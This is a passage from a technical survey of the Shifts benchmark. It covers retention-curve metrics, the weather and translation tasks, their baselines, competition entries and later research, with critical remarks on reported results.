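Traub and colleagues remark that the Shifts error-retention curve corresponds to their generalized risk curve. The two are identical for any error measure that is zero for the true answer, including right-or-wrong error and squared error. Shifts replaces each rejected prediction with the truth, which adds no error, while generalized risk leaves the prediction out of the sum, and both divide by $N$. R-AUC therefore avoids the fault that Traub and colleagues found in AURC, and their criticism of Shifts concerns only F1-AUC.

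The equivalence also provides a formula for taking R-AUC apart. Let $a$ be a classifier's accuracy, and let $F$ be the probability that a correct prediction has a higher confidence than a wrong one. ($F$ is itself an ROC-AUC, but for telling wrong answers from right ones, not shifted inputs from in-domain ones.) Then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-F)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the area added by ranking mistakes, and the second is the area that remains with a perfect ordering. In the weather task, single models classified precipitation with 55.5% accuracy and an R-AUC of 0.180, while the ensemble had 57.3% and 0.164. If each prediction counts as either right or wrong, $F$ is 67% for the single models and 70% for the ensemble. Roughly half of the ensemble's improvement in R-AUC then comes from better accuracy and half from better ordering. Under the same formula, PRR simplifies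 to $2F-1$, so accuracy drops out.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, points out that two confidence scores from the same classifier share its accuracy, so AUGRC always ranks them exactly as $F$ does and reporting both provides no independent check. This applies to Shifts when researchers compare uncertainty scores for one ensemble on a right-or-wrong task, but not on tasks such as predicting temperature or ship power, where errors vary in size.

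### Whole curves and single thresholds

The choice between selective and generalized risk matters less at a fixed threshold than over a whole curve. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a rule which keeps as many predictions as possible within a selective-risk budget also solves a problem with a generalized-risk budget, once the budget is multiplied by the coverage. The same rule can therefore be best under both definitions, and the disagreement arises from averaging over thresholds that may never be used.

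An average over thresholds can also hide a poor result at the threshold in use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes rejection policies that have a good area under the curve because they do well at 50% to 70% coverage, but do poorly at the chosen setting of 80%. In one comparison in *One Score, Two Decisions*, one confidence score did better over the whole curve, while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a 10% operating point, though the data were not sufficient to confirm either difference.

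*SIEVES* (2026) suggests that, for a system with a known tolerance for error, the share of questions it can answer within that tolerance may be more relevant than the area. The paper also warns that on a small dataset a few answers can change this share when the tolerance is low. An area is steadier because it draws on every prediction. That is a good reason to rank methods by R-AUC, but not to choose a model for deployment by R-AUC alone.

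## Weather prediction in new seasons and colder climates

Weather prediction has the simplest form of the five tasks. A model receives one table row describing the weather expected at one place and time, and predicts either the air temperature two metres above the ground or the type of precipitation. The 2021 competition used only temperature prediction. The organisers ranked entries by R-AUC with squared error as the error measure, according to Yandex Research's page for that track, *Weather Prediction*.

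### What the table contains

Yandex's weather service logged the data while producing its forecasts between September 2018 and September 2019. The table has 10 million rows and 129 columns, of which 123 are features, two are targets, and four record the time, latitude, longitude and climate type.

The targets come from about 8,000 weather stations around the world, each reporting roughly every three hours. The nine precipitation classes combine cloud cover with rain, sleet, snow or dry weather, and range from clear and dry to overcast with snow.

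Nearly all the features come from three physical forecast models, programs that simulate the atmosphere on a grid. The Canadian Meteorological Center's model supplies 56 features and the American Global Forecast System (GFS) supplies 50. Another 13 come from the Weather Research and Forecasting model, which Yandex ran on its own servers with grid cells six kilometres wide. These features give temperature at many heights, wind, humidity, cloud, rain and snow, and how far ahead each forecast was made. The other four features are the height of the sun, the height of the ground, and the location's usual temperature and pressure.

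Several columns are forecasts of the quantity to be predicted, since all three physical models give the temperature at two metres. A learning system therefore starts with up to three forecasts and has to learn when each tends to be wrong. For example, a station at the bottom of a valley may regularly be colder at night than the average for its grid cell. Meteorologists call correcting such errors post-processing.

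Malinin and colleagues presented the weather data as a substitute for medical and financial tables, which also drift over time and cover some groups much better than others but are hard to get at this size. However, the weather data includes columns of forecasts from physical models. These models apply the same laws in Siberia in June as in Spain in January, so their forecasts stay useful in places absent from the training data. A table of loan applications has no such columns, so a model trained on one could degrade much more when conditions change.

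Yandex's engineers chose the 123 features by judgement and by how much each had helped their production system. They also removed station readings that disagreed with earlier readings or with nearby stations. This filter removes errors from faulty thermometers, but may also have removed some real extremes, which are hard to forecast. Nobody can check this, because Yandex deleted the raw data to save disk space.

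### Training in the northern winter, testing in the northern summer

The canonical partition shifts the season and the climate together.

| Part | Period | Climates | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | Tropical, dry, mild temperate | 3,129,592 |
| In-domain development | Same as training | Same as training | 50,000 |
| In-domain evaluation | Same as training | Same as training | 561,105 |
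| Shifted development | 8 July to 1 September 2019 | Snow | 50,000 |
| Shifted evaluation | 14 May to 8 July 2019 | Snow and polar | 576,626 |

The climate types come from the Köppen classification, a standard map that assigns every half-degree square of the globe to one of five main types. Almost two-thirds of the training rows are from mild temperate climates. Only 9% of the shifted evaluation rows come from polar stations, so the shifted scores mostly reflect performance in snow climates, which have cold winters and cover much of Russia and Canada.

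The shifted rows come from colder climates, but they are warmer on average than the training rows because they date from the northern summer, while most of the training rows date from the northern winter. Models therefore have to forecast warm months in places with cold winters.

Malinin and colleagues also added two artificial rows to the training set so that every precipitation class has at least one example. Each row has the average value of every feature, so it carries no information about the weather associated with its class. A model cannot realistically learn a class that has only artificial examples.

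The published results use the partition in the table. The competition page instead describes 111 features, training data up to 1 July and test data from the following month, which seems to be an earlier plan.

### Trees, transformers and their ensembles

The main baseline is CatBoost, an open-source program that builds gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sends each row through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the GFS temperature is above 10 degrees, until it reaches an endpoint with a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects part of the earlier trees' error. For temperature, Malinin and colleagues used 20,000 trees per model, each up to eight questions deep, and trained ten models with different random seeds. Each model took less than eight hours to train on an ordinary laptop.

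Each model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the temperature $y$. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution:

$$-\ln p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If a forecast is 2 degrees off, the loss is 2.92 with a predicted variance of 1 and 2.11 with a predicted variance of 4. If the forecast is exactly right, the losses are 0.92 and 1.61. The model therefore gets the lowest loss by predicting a larger variance where its errors tend to be larger.

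The second baseline is the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables that turns each value in a row into a vector and combines the vectors with attention, the mechanism used in large language models. Malinin and colleagues ran it as a single model, with Monte Carlo dropout, and as a deep ensemble. They also combined the deep ensemble with the ten CatBoost models.

The table gives their results on the evaluation data, with root mean squared error (RMSE) in degrees Celsius. The last column divides each model's R-AUC by half its average squared error, which is the R-AUC it would get if its uncertainty scores were useless.

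| Model | RMSE, in-domain | RMSE, shifted | R-AUC | R-AUC as a share of random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, single | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.320 | 99% |
| CatBoost, ensemble | 1.52 | 2.37 | 1.335 | 67% |
| FT-Transformer, single | 1.62 | 2.40 | 1.386 | 66% |
| FT-Transformer, Monte Carlo dropout | 1.59 | 2.34 | 1.321 | 65% |
| FT-Transformer, deep ensemble | 1.51 | 2.24 | 1.168 | 63% |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 | 2.25 | 1.151 | 63% |

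Every model's error is 0.7 to 1.0 degrees higher on the shifted data than on the in-domain data. Ensembling helps more on the shifted data. With CatBoost, it lowers the error by 0.23 degrees on shifted data and by 0.08 degrees on in-domain data.

Ensembling CatBoost models lowers R-AUC from 2.320 to 1.335. The single model's R-AUC is 99% of what random ordering would give, so its predicted variances are almost useless for ranking its errors. Better accuracy accounts for only about a third of the improvement, and the rest comes from replacing those variances with a more informative score.

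The single model was also badly overconfident. On the development data, Lakara and colleagues measured an average relative gap of 3.55 between its predicted and actual errors, compared with 1.08 for the ensemble. A gap that large is possible only if the actual errors are several times larger than the predicted ones. Overfitting is the likely cause. After 20,000 trees, a model makes small errors on its training rows, so it learns to predict variances that are too small for new rows.

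A single FT-Transformer already ranks its errors about as well as an ensemble of ten CatBoost models, so it gains less from ensembling. A deep ensemble of FT-Transformers lowers R-AUC by 16%, mostly through better accuracy, compared with 42% for CatBoost.

Malinin and colleagues' conclusion that combining the tree and FT-Transformer ensembles works best holds only in-domain. On shifted rows, the combination has an RMSE of 2.25, against 2.24 for the FT-Transformers alone. Adding the trees does not improve robustness there, although they take less compute to train.

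The CatBoost ensemble classifies precipitation correctly 68.2% of the time on in-domain data and 46.7% on shifted data. Always predicting the most common class would be right 37.9% and 30.0% of the time, respectively, so the ensemble's advantage over that baseline shrinks by almost half under the shift. The neural networks are slightly more accurate, with the deep ensemble reaching 48.0% on shifted data.

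The results omit an obvious baseline, the raw temperature forecast from any of the three physical models. Without it, readers can't tell how much the learned corrections add, or whether they still help at all in a snow climate in June. This baseline would be easy to calculate because the forecasts are already columns in the table.

### Which uncertainty score is best at what

Malinin and colleagues compared three uncertainty scores for ensemble temperature forecasts: total variance and two measures of knowledge uncertainty, the variance of the members' means and expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL). The table gives the evaluation results in per cent. For F1-AUC, a forecast is acceptable if it is within one degree of the true temperature, a difference most people cannot feel.

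| Ensemble | Metric | Total variance | Variance of means | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | F1-AUC | 52.4 | 49.8 | 50.4 |
| FT-Transformer | F1-AUC | 53.8 | 51.8 | 53.6 |
| Combined | F1-AUC | 54.1 | 52.1 | 51.4 |
| CatBoost | ROC-AUC | 66.0 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| FT-Transformer | ROC-AUC | 65.0 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Combined | ROC-AUC | 67.8 | 75.4 | 79.3 |

With CatBoost, as expected, total variance is better at finding errors (F1-AUC) and knowledge uncertainty is far better at detecting shift (ROC-AUC). The same pattern is faint with the FT-Transformer, where EPKL finds acceptable forecasts almost as well as total variance does and no score exceeds 69% at detecting shift. The FT-Transformer ensemble is more accurate but worse at detecting shift, so a forecasting service that needs an alarm for unfamiliar conditions might reasonably keep a CatBoost ensemble just to detect shift.

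Even for finding errors, the advantage of total variance depends on the metric. When Lakara and colleagues scored the ten CatBoost models on the development data, EPKL had the best R-AUC at 1.227, compared with 1.271 for total variance and 1.287 for the variance of the means. A plausible reason is that a few very bad forecasts weigh heavily in R-AUC but not in F1-AUC.

Their figures also show an inconsistency in the published baseline. Malinin and colleagues report an R-AUC of 1.227 for the ensemble on the development data and attribute it to total variance. The number matches EPKL instead, while the F1 scores beside it match total variance. The evaluation figure of 1.335 may also come from EPKL. The difference is only a few hundredths, but it matters for anyone trying to reproduce the baseline.

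The CatBoost scores show the same split in the precipitation task. Negative confidence has the best F1-AUC, 58.2% against 57.0% for the measures of knowledge uncertainty, but its ROC-AUC is only 66.2%, compared with about 83.5% for those measures.

One entry in the precipitation results is almost certainly a mistake. Confidence from the FT-Transformer ensemble has a ROC-AUC of 30.7%, well below chance, while entropy from the same ensemble has 70.4%. The two scores usually rank predictions in nearly the same order. Subtracting 30.7% from 100% gives 69.3%, about what one would expect for confidence, so somebody probably forgot to negate the confidence scores.

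### How much of the gap comes from missing data

The gap between in-domain and shifted errors could arise because the models lacked training data for those seasons and climates, or because temperature there is harder to forecast whatever the training data. Malinin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training CatBoost on additional data and testing it on the same shifted evaluation rows.

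| Added to the training data | RMSE, single model | RMSE, ensemble | Precipitation accuracy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.60 | 2.37 | 46.7% |
| Missing climates | 2.62 | 2.26 | 50.4% |
| Missing seasons | 2.28 | 2.16 | 50.2% |
| Both | 2.15 | 2.04 | 53.0% |

For temperature, the missing seasons had about twice the effect of the missing climates. In the ensemble, the effects were nearly additive, at 0.21 degrees for seasons, 0.11 for climates, and 0.33 for both together. For precipitation, the two effects were about equal. Adding climates did not improve the single temperature model.

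Adding both kinds of missing data to one CatBoost model's training set lowered the error on shifted data by 0.45 degrees, while going from one model to an ensemble of ten lowered it by 0.23. But the extra data reduced in-domain precipitation accuracy from 68.2% to 66.7%, perhaps because models of the same size had more kinds of weather to cover.

With all the extra data added, the ensemble's error on the shifted data was still 2.04 degrees, compared with about 1.5 in-domain. The extra data reduced the original gap of 0.85 degrees by 0.33. Malinin and colleagues label this last experiment "no shift". If that is right, about three-fifths of the original gap is not caused by shift, and the snow and polar rows are just harder to predict.

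The label slightly overstates what the added data covers. Adding only climates leaves a shift in time, so the added climate data must come from the training months. Similarly, the added seasonal data must come from the training climates, because adding only seasons leaves a shift in climate. Together they cover cold climates in winter and warm climates in summer, but not cold climates in summer, which make up the test data. That combination was still new to the models, so shift explains at least two-fifths of the gap.

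A cleaner experiment would train on some snow and polar rows from May to July and test on others. The split would need care, because rows from the same station a few hours apart are nearly the same. The existing results already show that the difference between in-domain and shifted error overstates the damage from shift, since much of that difference would probably remain for a model trained on data from every climate and season.

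### The winning entry of 2021

Ivan Bondarenko of Novosibirsk State University and Huawei won the weather track with neural networks. Bondarenko (2021) describes the method in *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning*.

He first filled missing input values with −1 and replaced every value with the number of its quantile bin, so that each bin of a column holds about the same number of training rows. He then rescaled the columns to mean zero and variance one and used principal component analysis to remove linear correlations between them.

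The network itself is a plain stack of fully connected layers, with 512 units in each. Deep stacks of this kind are hard to train because the signals that adjust the weights tend to shrink on the way back through the layers. Bondarenko therefore used self-normalising networks, which pass the output $s$ of each unit through a function called SELU:

$$f(s)=\begin{cases}1.0507\,s & s>0\\ 1.0507\cdot 1.6733\,(e^{s}-1) & s\le 0\end{cases}$$

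The constants are chosen so that, with suitable starting weights, the outputs of every layer stay near mean zero and variance one. An automatic search selected 12 layers, and he later extended the stack to 18 by hand.

The last layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the temperature, and a softplus function keeps the standard deviation positive. The training loss is the same normal log-likelihood that the CatBoost baseline uses.

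Bondarenko also used multitask learning, training the network on a second, easier task. He sorted the temperatures into coarse classes. After the 12th layer, an extra loss pulls the internal representations of rows from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart. The remaining six layers then use these representations to predict the exact temperature. Bondarenko calls this design hierarchical because the coarse task is trained at an earlier layer than the fine one. He borrowed the idea from language processing, where grammar builds on the forms of words.

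Finally, he trained 20 such networks, each with a different training-validation split of the training data, and combined them. He did not train on the development or evaluation sets.

The table compares the evaluation scores of leading entries with the baselines.

| Model | R-AUC |
|---|---|
| Bondarenko, full method | 1.141 |
| Bondarenko, without quantile bins | 1.142 |
| CatBoost and FT-Transformer ensembles combined (baseline) | 1.151 |
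| Bondarenko, without quantile bins, ordinary classification as the easier task | 1.153 |
| CabbeanWeather | 1.158 |
| KDDI Research | 1.159 |
| FT-Transformer ensemble (baseline) | 1.168 |
| CatBoost ensemble (official competition baseline) | 1.335 |

The CatBoost ensemble came 55th out of 73 submissions, and three versions of Bondarenko's method took the first three places. But the margins among the leaders were small. The quantile bins improved the score by 0.001, and the grouping loss improved it by 0.012. The organisers' combination of CatBoost and FT-Transformers, which was not the competition baseline, would have beaten every other team. The large improvement came from replacing trees with neural networks, and any competent neural ensemble seems to have achieved it.

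Bondarenko did not test the method without the self-normalising layers, without the second task, or with only a single network, so his results do not show which component mattered most. He also reports only R-AUC for the final method, so it is unclear whether it won because its forecasts were more accurate or because its uncertainty scores were better.

He offers two reasons why neural networks should beat trees. Training picks a tree's questions greedily, one at a time, but adjusts all of a network's layers together. Trees also cannot extrapolate, because beyond the training range they keep returning the value of their last endpoint. He illustrates this with a made-up curve on which a small network continues the trend and a tree goes flat.

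The baselines give the argument about extrapolation some support. A single CatBoost model and a single FT-Transformer have almost the same in-domain error, but on shifted rows the FT-Transformer's error is 0.2 degrees lower. Bondarenko's own method is evidence against the argument. Quantile bins put any value beyond the training range into the outermost bin, so the network never receives a value outside the range it trained on for that column. The version with bins did as well as the one without. If extrapolation helps, it does so on new combinations of values that are each within the training range.

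### The other competition entries

Yandex Research awarded second place to Stepan Andreev and Andrey Elnikov of the team CabbeanWeather, and third to Ryoichi Kojima, Guillaume Habault, Roberto Legaspi and Shinya Wada of KDDI Research. The leaderboard that Bondarenko reproduces lists their methods only by name, as "Steel box v2" and "more seed ens". The second name presumably means an ensemble with more random seeds. The two teams' scores differed by 0.002.

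*Robust Calibration For Improved Weather Prediction Under Distributional Shift* (Gilda, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth team's attempt, which did not reach the top places. The team split the training data into six parts, separating the earlier months from the later ones in each of the three climates. They trained one neural network on each part and another on all the data, then tested on the shifted development set, which comes from snow climates in summer. The networks output a mixture of five distributions instead of a single normal distribution.

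The accuracy of the six separate networks depended heavily on the source of their training data. The average absolute error on the snow data was 2.02 degrees for the network trained on the later months in mild climates and 3.06 degrees for the one trained on the earlier months in the tropics. Training on all the data gave an error of 1.74 degrees, lower than that of any of the six networks or their combination (1.81).

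The combination had a worse problem. Gilda and colleagues weighted each network's forecast by the inverse of its predicted variance, a common rule that treats the errors of the networks as independent. Under that rule six networks that each predict a variance of 6 produce a combined variance of 1. Networks trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so the combined forecast was far too confident. Its negative log-likelihood was 7.39, against 2.26 for the network trained on everything. (Total variance does not have this fault.)

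They also tried calibration, which rescales the predicted uncertainties to match the errors on held-out data. They call it indispensable, but for the network it improved the log-likelihood in only three of eight comparisons and worsened it in the other five, including the one for the network trained on everything. The held-out data came from the training climates, and uncertainties that fit those climates may not fit a snow climate in summer. Choosing the calibration set climate by climate helped very little.

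Gilda and colleagues suggest that neural networks can be more accurate than boosted trees on the weather data, but their CatBoost models had only 500 trees, compared with 20,000 in the official baseline. Their best network had an RMSE of 2.33 on the shifted development data, about the same as a single official CatBoost model (2.30) and worse than the ensemble of ten (2.12). Unlike the FT-Transformer results, this result is not evidence that networks are more accurate.

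### Later research on the weather data

Researchers who design neural networks for tables have mostly used the weather data to test accuracy without distributional shift. They took a sample of about 397,000 in-domain rows and split it randomly into training and test parts. This sample is one of the datasets used to test TabR, a neural network that looks up similar training rows before making each prediction.

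The strongest criticism of this practice came from Yandex itself, in *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024). They reviewed 100 datasets commonly used to test models on tables and found 11 with data leakage, meaning that the training data included information that would be missing in practice. The in-domain weather sample was one of the 11, because a random split lets a model use rows from the future to predict the past. If a station reports at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00, the first and last reports may be in the training data and the middle one in the test. This gives a large advantage to models that look up similar rows, and Rubachev and colleagues note that TabR, which works this way, improves greatly on this data.

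They do not make this criticism of the official shifted sets, which come from other months and climates. But the benchmark's in-domain evaluation set is exposed to the same problem, because it covers the same period and climates as the training data. The models are not given the time or place of a row, but the 119 forecast columns describe the weather in such detail that neighbouring rows must be very similar. The in-domain error of 1.5 degrees therefore probably underestimates the error on next week's weather, and this may explain some of the gap between the in-domain and shifted errors. The dataset includes timestamps, so anyone can make a stricter split by holding back the last weeks of the training period.

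Rubachev and colleagues assembled a replacement benchmark of eight datasets, all split by time. One of them is also a temperature prediction task, but it uses new data, with 605,000 rows sampled from six million. It provides an independent check on what the Shifts results seemed to show about tree-based models and neural networks.

| Model on the TabReD weather data | RMSE |
|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1.463 |
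| TabR | 1.467 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.469 |
| Ensemble of simple networks with encoded inputs | 1.495 |
| FT-Transformer | 1.510 |
| Plain network | 1.547 |
| Self-normalising network | 1.565 |
| Linear model | 1.768 |

Tree-based models do best here, and the self-normalising network, the type that won the Shifts competition, does worse than a plain one. Its average rank over all eight datasets was 6.6, against 5.0 for the plain network. Bondarenko had predicted that neural networks would overtake trees on tabular data as they had in computer vision, though he said he needed more datasets to confirm this. These results do not support his prediction, but they do not test his full method, which also used a 20-member ensemble and a second task.

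The type of shift also differs, since TabReD's rows drift gradually over time, whereas the Shifts evaluation jumps to another season and climate. Rubachev and colleagues compared time-based splits with random splits of the same size and found that boosted trees led networks by less on the time-based splits. This fits the Shifts results, in which CatBoost fell behind the FT-Transformer only on shifted rows. Trees may be the better choice for mild drift and networks for a large jump, but two weather datasets are not much evidence for a general rule.

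TabR matched the boosted trees on the new weather data, where the split by time gives it no rows from the future. Looking up similar past weather therefore seems useful in itself, and leakage may explain only part of TabR's success on the Shifts sample. On most of the other TabReD datasets, it did worse than the plain network or no better.

Research on tabular data that drifts over time has since continued with TabReD's datasets. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compares several ways of dividing the same eight datasets for training and validation, and reports RMSE for the regression tasks. Neither it nor TabReD evaluates uncertainty estimates. Among the tabular studies, only those by the 2021 competitors did so, and Gilda and colleagues used only the development data. Researchers have used the weather data far more than the joint test of forecasts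 and uncertainty on unfamiliar weather, which distinguished the task from ordinary tabular prediction.

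## Machine translation from news text to Reddit comments

The second task of 2021 was to translate English sentences into Russian. People type slang, misspellings and emojis into translation services, but developers train the systems mostly on edited text. Malinin and colleagues reproduced this mismatch by training on news and parliamentary text and testing on both news and Reddit comments.

### The training text and the test sentences

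The training data come from the 2020 edition of WMT, the annual translation workshop whose 2019 robustness track used Reddit comments.

| Part | Source | Sentences | Average English length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | WMT 2020 corpus | 62 million | 23.9 |
| In-domain development | Newstest'19, a WMT news test | 1,997 | 24.5 |
| In-domain evaluation | Global Voices, a news site | 3,000 | 25.1 |
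| Shifted development | Reddit, from the 2019 robustness track | 1,362 | 17.2 |
| Shifted evaluation | Reddit, newly collected | 3,063 | 16.1 |

The competition page, Yandex Research's *Machine Translation*, instead lists Newstest'20 as the development set and the 2019 track as the source of the shifted evaluation sentences. The table follows the Shifts paper, which is more detailed.

The two Reddit sets may differ in how unusual their language is. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) reports that the track's organisers used a language model to pick out noisy comments. For the evaluation set, Yandex collected 100,000 comments, split them into sentences, drew 3,500 at random and removed single words and strings without letters. Malinin and colleagues mention no noise filter at this stage, so these sentences may be closer to ordinary Reddit language.

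Yandex staff marked each Reddit sentence with any of seven anomalies that applied: punctuation, spelling, capitalisation, fluency (such as a missing preposition), slang, emojis, and tags such as usernames or code. These flags could show which anomalies harm translation most. Malinin and colleagues chart how often the flags occur together but give no translation scores for each flag.

### Correcting the English before translation

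The Reddit comments had no Russian translations, so Yandex made them. Editors first corrected the grammar, spelling and punctuation, with instructions to keep the informal style. Professional translators then translated the corrected English. The models receive the uncorrected comments.

The reference is therefore a translation of a slightly different sentence from the model's input. If a comment reads "there so mad", the editor changes it to "they're so mad", and the translator writes normal Russian. To score well, a model has to translate the intended meaning and ignore the mistake. This suits a service whose users want to understand a comment, but not one that tries to keep the writer's voice, because a system that reproduced careless spelling in Russian would lose points. If the editor misreads a comment, the error also passes into the reference, and a system that translated the comment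 correctly scores worse. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) discusses the wider problem of evaluating translations of text by ordinary users.

Malinin and colleagues do not report results for the same model on both the original and the corrected English. That comparison would show how much of its loss on Reddit comes from mistakes in the text.

### Why uncertainty is hard to measure for a sentence

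A translation system writes its output one word piece at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence $x$ and the pieces $y_{<l}$ already written. The probability of a whole translation $y$ with $L$ pieces is the product:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)$$

The entropy of this distribution would be a natural measure of total uncertainty, but computing it requires a sum over every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 40,000 pieces, there are about $4\times10^{73}$ outputs of 16 pieces. Systems therefore use only a few candidates, usually found by beam search. A beam search of width five keeps the five most probable partial translations at each step and ends with five complete ones.

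Length also distorts the probabilities. A translation of five pieces, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of 0.33, while one of 20 such pieces has a probability of 0.01, even though the system gave every piece the same probability. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the pieces.

A harder problem is that a sentence has many correct translations. A system may have little uncertainty about the meaning and still divide its probability among many wordings. A low probability for one translation can therefore mean either that there are many good translations or that the system has not produced a good one.

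Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, used Monte Carlo dropout to try to get around the number of possible outputs. Their uncertainty score rises as the translations from repeated runs overlap less. They could use it to detect when a German–English system received Dutch, which shares many words with German.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* describes how to average the probabilities of an ensemble's members and measure their disagreement, either at each step or for whole translations. The Shifts baseline uses one of the simplest scores, the negative log-likelihood averaged over the five candidates. Malinin and colleagues treat this score as data uncertainty for a single model and as total uncertainty for the ensemble.

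### BLEU, GLEU and the confidence-weighted score

BLEU, the traditional measure of translation quality, counts how many runs of one to four words in a system's output also appear in the reference, and penalises output that is too short. It pools the counts over a whole test set and is unstable for a single sentence, so it cannot supply the error per sentence that a retention curve needs. Shifts therefore uses GLEU, which counts the matching runs within one sentence and divides by the number of runs in the output or the reference, whichever is larger. Both scores go from 0 to 100. (Malinin and colleagues cite papers on two different metrics called GLEU, one of them made for grammar correction. The competition used the version in NLTK, a language-processing library, which works as described here.)

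Suppose the reference is "he is very tired today" and a system offers two candidates. English stands in for Russian here.

| Candidate | Matching runs | GLEU | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| he is very tired now | 10 of 14 | 71.4 | 0.6 |
| today he feels exhausted | 2 of 14 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

Expected GLEU (eGLEU) weights each candidate by the model's confidence in it. For $N$ sentences with $H$ candidates each,

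$$\text{eGLEU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_{i,h}\,\text{GLEU}_{i,h}$$

where the weights for each sentence sum to one. The example gives 0.6 × 71.4 + 0.4 × 14.3 = 48.6. The error for the retention curve is 100 minus this, or 51.4. The score maxGLEU takes the best candidate, here 71.4, and shows what the system could achieve if it always ranked its own candidates correctly.

The second candidate is a faithful translation but scores very low. "He is not tired today" means the opposite of the reference, yet it would score 42.9, three times as high.

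### How the baseline performs

The baseline is an ensemble of three large Transformers, the type of neural network behind most translation systems and language models. Each took about 48 hours to train on eight V100 graphics processors. The table gives the results on the evaluation data, and its single-model column shows the average result of the three models.

| Score | Data | Single model | Ensemble |
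|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | News | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| BLEU | Reddit | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| eGLEU | Both | 26.8 | 27.2 |
| maxGLEU | Both | 32.7 | 33.3 |
| R-AUC (lower is better) | Both | 34.80 | 34.57 |
| F1-AUC | Both | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| F1@95% | Both | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| ROC-AUC | Both | 79.2% | 80.1% |

The ensemble's BLEU is 8.5 points lower on Reddit than on news. Unusual language probably explains much of the drop, but the two test sets also differ in subject, sentence length and how their reference translations were made. BLEU scores from different test sets are also only roughly comparable.

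The gap between eGLEU and maxGLEU is about six points, far more than the gain from ensembling. Better ranking of the candidates could therefore help, but some of the gap is due to chance, because one of five acceptable translations will happen to share the most words with the reference, and no system could predict which.

### Why the ensemble gains so little

Ensembling lowers R-AUC by 0.23, or less than 1%, and almost all of that comes from slightly better translations. The single models have an average error of 73.2, so random ordering would give an R-AUC of 36.6, and their actual R-AUC is 95% of that. The ensemble has an average error of 72.8, so random ordering would give 36.4, and its actual R-AUC is also 95% of that, which means its uncertainty scores order its errors no better than a single model's.

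The metric is part of the reason. Even good translations usually share few sequences of words with the reference, so most errors are large and similar in size. When errors are like this, R-AUC mainly reflects accuracy.

The F1 scores show that the uncertainty estimates help identify which translations are acceptable. The ensemble's F1@95% of 0.36 implies that about a fifth of its translations count as acceptable. With that share, ordering the translations at random would give an F1-AUC of about 0.27, and ordering them perfectly would give about 0.58. The ensemble scores 0.38, roughly a third of the way from random to perfect.

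The ensemble's small size is a less likely explanation. Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, trained five large Transformers on the same WMT 2020 data. Their ensemble scored 26.8 BLEU on a news test, about half a point above their single models' 26.3. The three-member ensemble in Shifts had the same gain. The members probably share weaknesses because their training data contained little Reddit language, but nobody has tested this.

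Switching to a different model helped far more than ensembling. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned mBART, a network pretrained on text in many languages, on the WMT 2020 data. It scored 31.0 BLEU on news and 24.4 on Reddit, which is 0.9 and 2.9 points better than the Shifts ensemble. Their test sets match the Shifts evaluation sets in size and average length, so the comparison should be close to fair. If eGLEU rose by as much as BLEU, R-AUC would fall by roughly 0.9, about four times the gain from ensembling.

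### The track without a winner

No translation entry beat the baseline in 2021. The number of teams that tried is unknown, because Yandex Research gave no figures for individual tracks and the leaderboard on the translation page is empty.

The organisers gave no reason for the outcome either, so any explanation is a guess. A plausible one is the amount of computing required. Training the three baseline models took about 1,150 GPU-hours, while a weather model took less than eight hours on a laptop. Vazhentsev and colleagues later used about 1,600 GPU-hours on their English–Russian experiments. Competitors could download the baseline models and look for a better uncertainty score without any training, but in this task a better score improves R-AUC only slightly. The surest way to win was to build a better translation system, which takes a specialist team, and the first prize was $5,000.

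The result is weak evidence that the baseline was hard to beat. The mBART scores suggest that a team with enough computing power could have beaten it by starting from a pretrained model, although Vazhentsev and colleagues did not calculate R-AUC.

### Later tests on the Reddit sentences

Vazhentsev and colleagues used the Reddit comments in Shifts to test how well uncertainty scores detect unfamiliar text. They compared scores from ensembles of five mBART models with scores from a single model and with density methods, which measure how far an input lies from the training data.

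Their main density method uses the Mahalanobis distance. The part of the network that reads the source sentence, called the encoder, turns it into a set of vectors, and the method averages these into one vector $h(x)$. It fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the vectors of the training sentences, and the uncertainty score is

$$U(x)=(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu)$$

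A sentence scores high if it is far from the average in a direction where the training sentences vary little. The table gives the ROC-AUC for telling Reddit comments from in-domain text.

| Uncertainty score | English–Russian | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability per word piece, single model | 79% | 67% |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty per word piece | 81% | 64% |
| Ensemble, mutual information per word piece | 70% | 66% |
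| Difference between dropout translations (Xiao and colleagues) | 55% | 56% |
| Mahalanobis distance, encoder | 72% | 75% |

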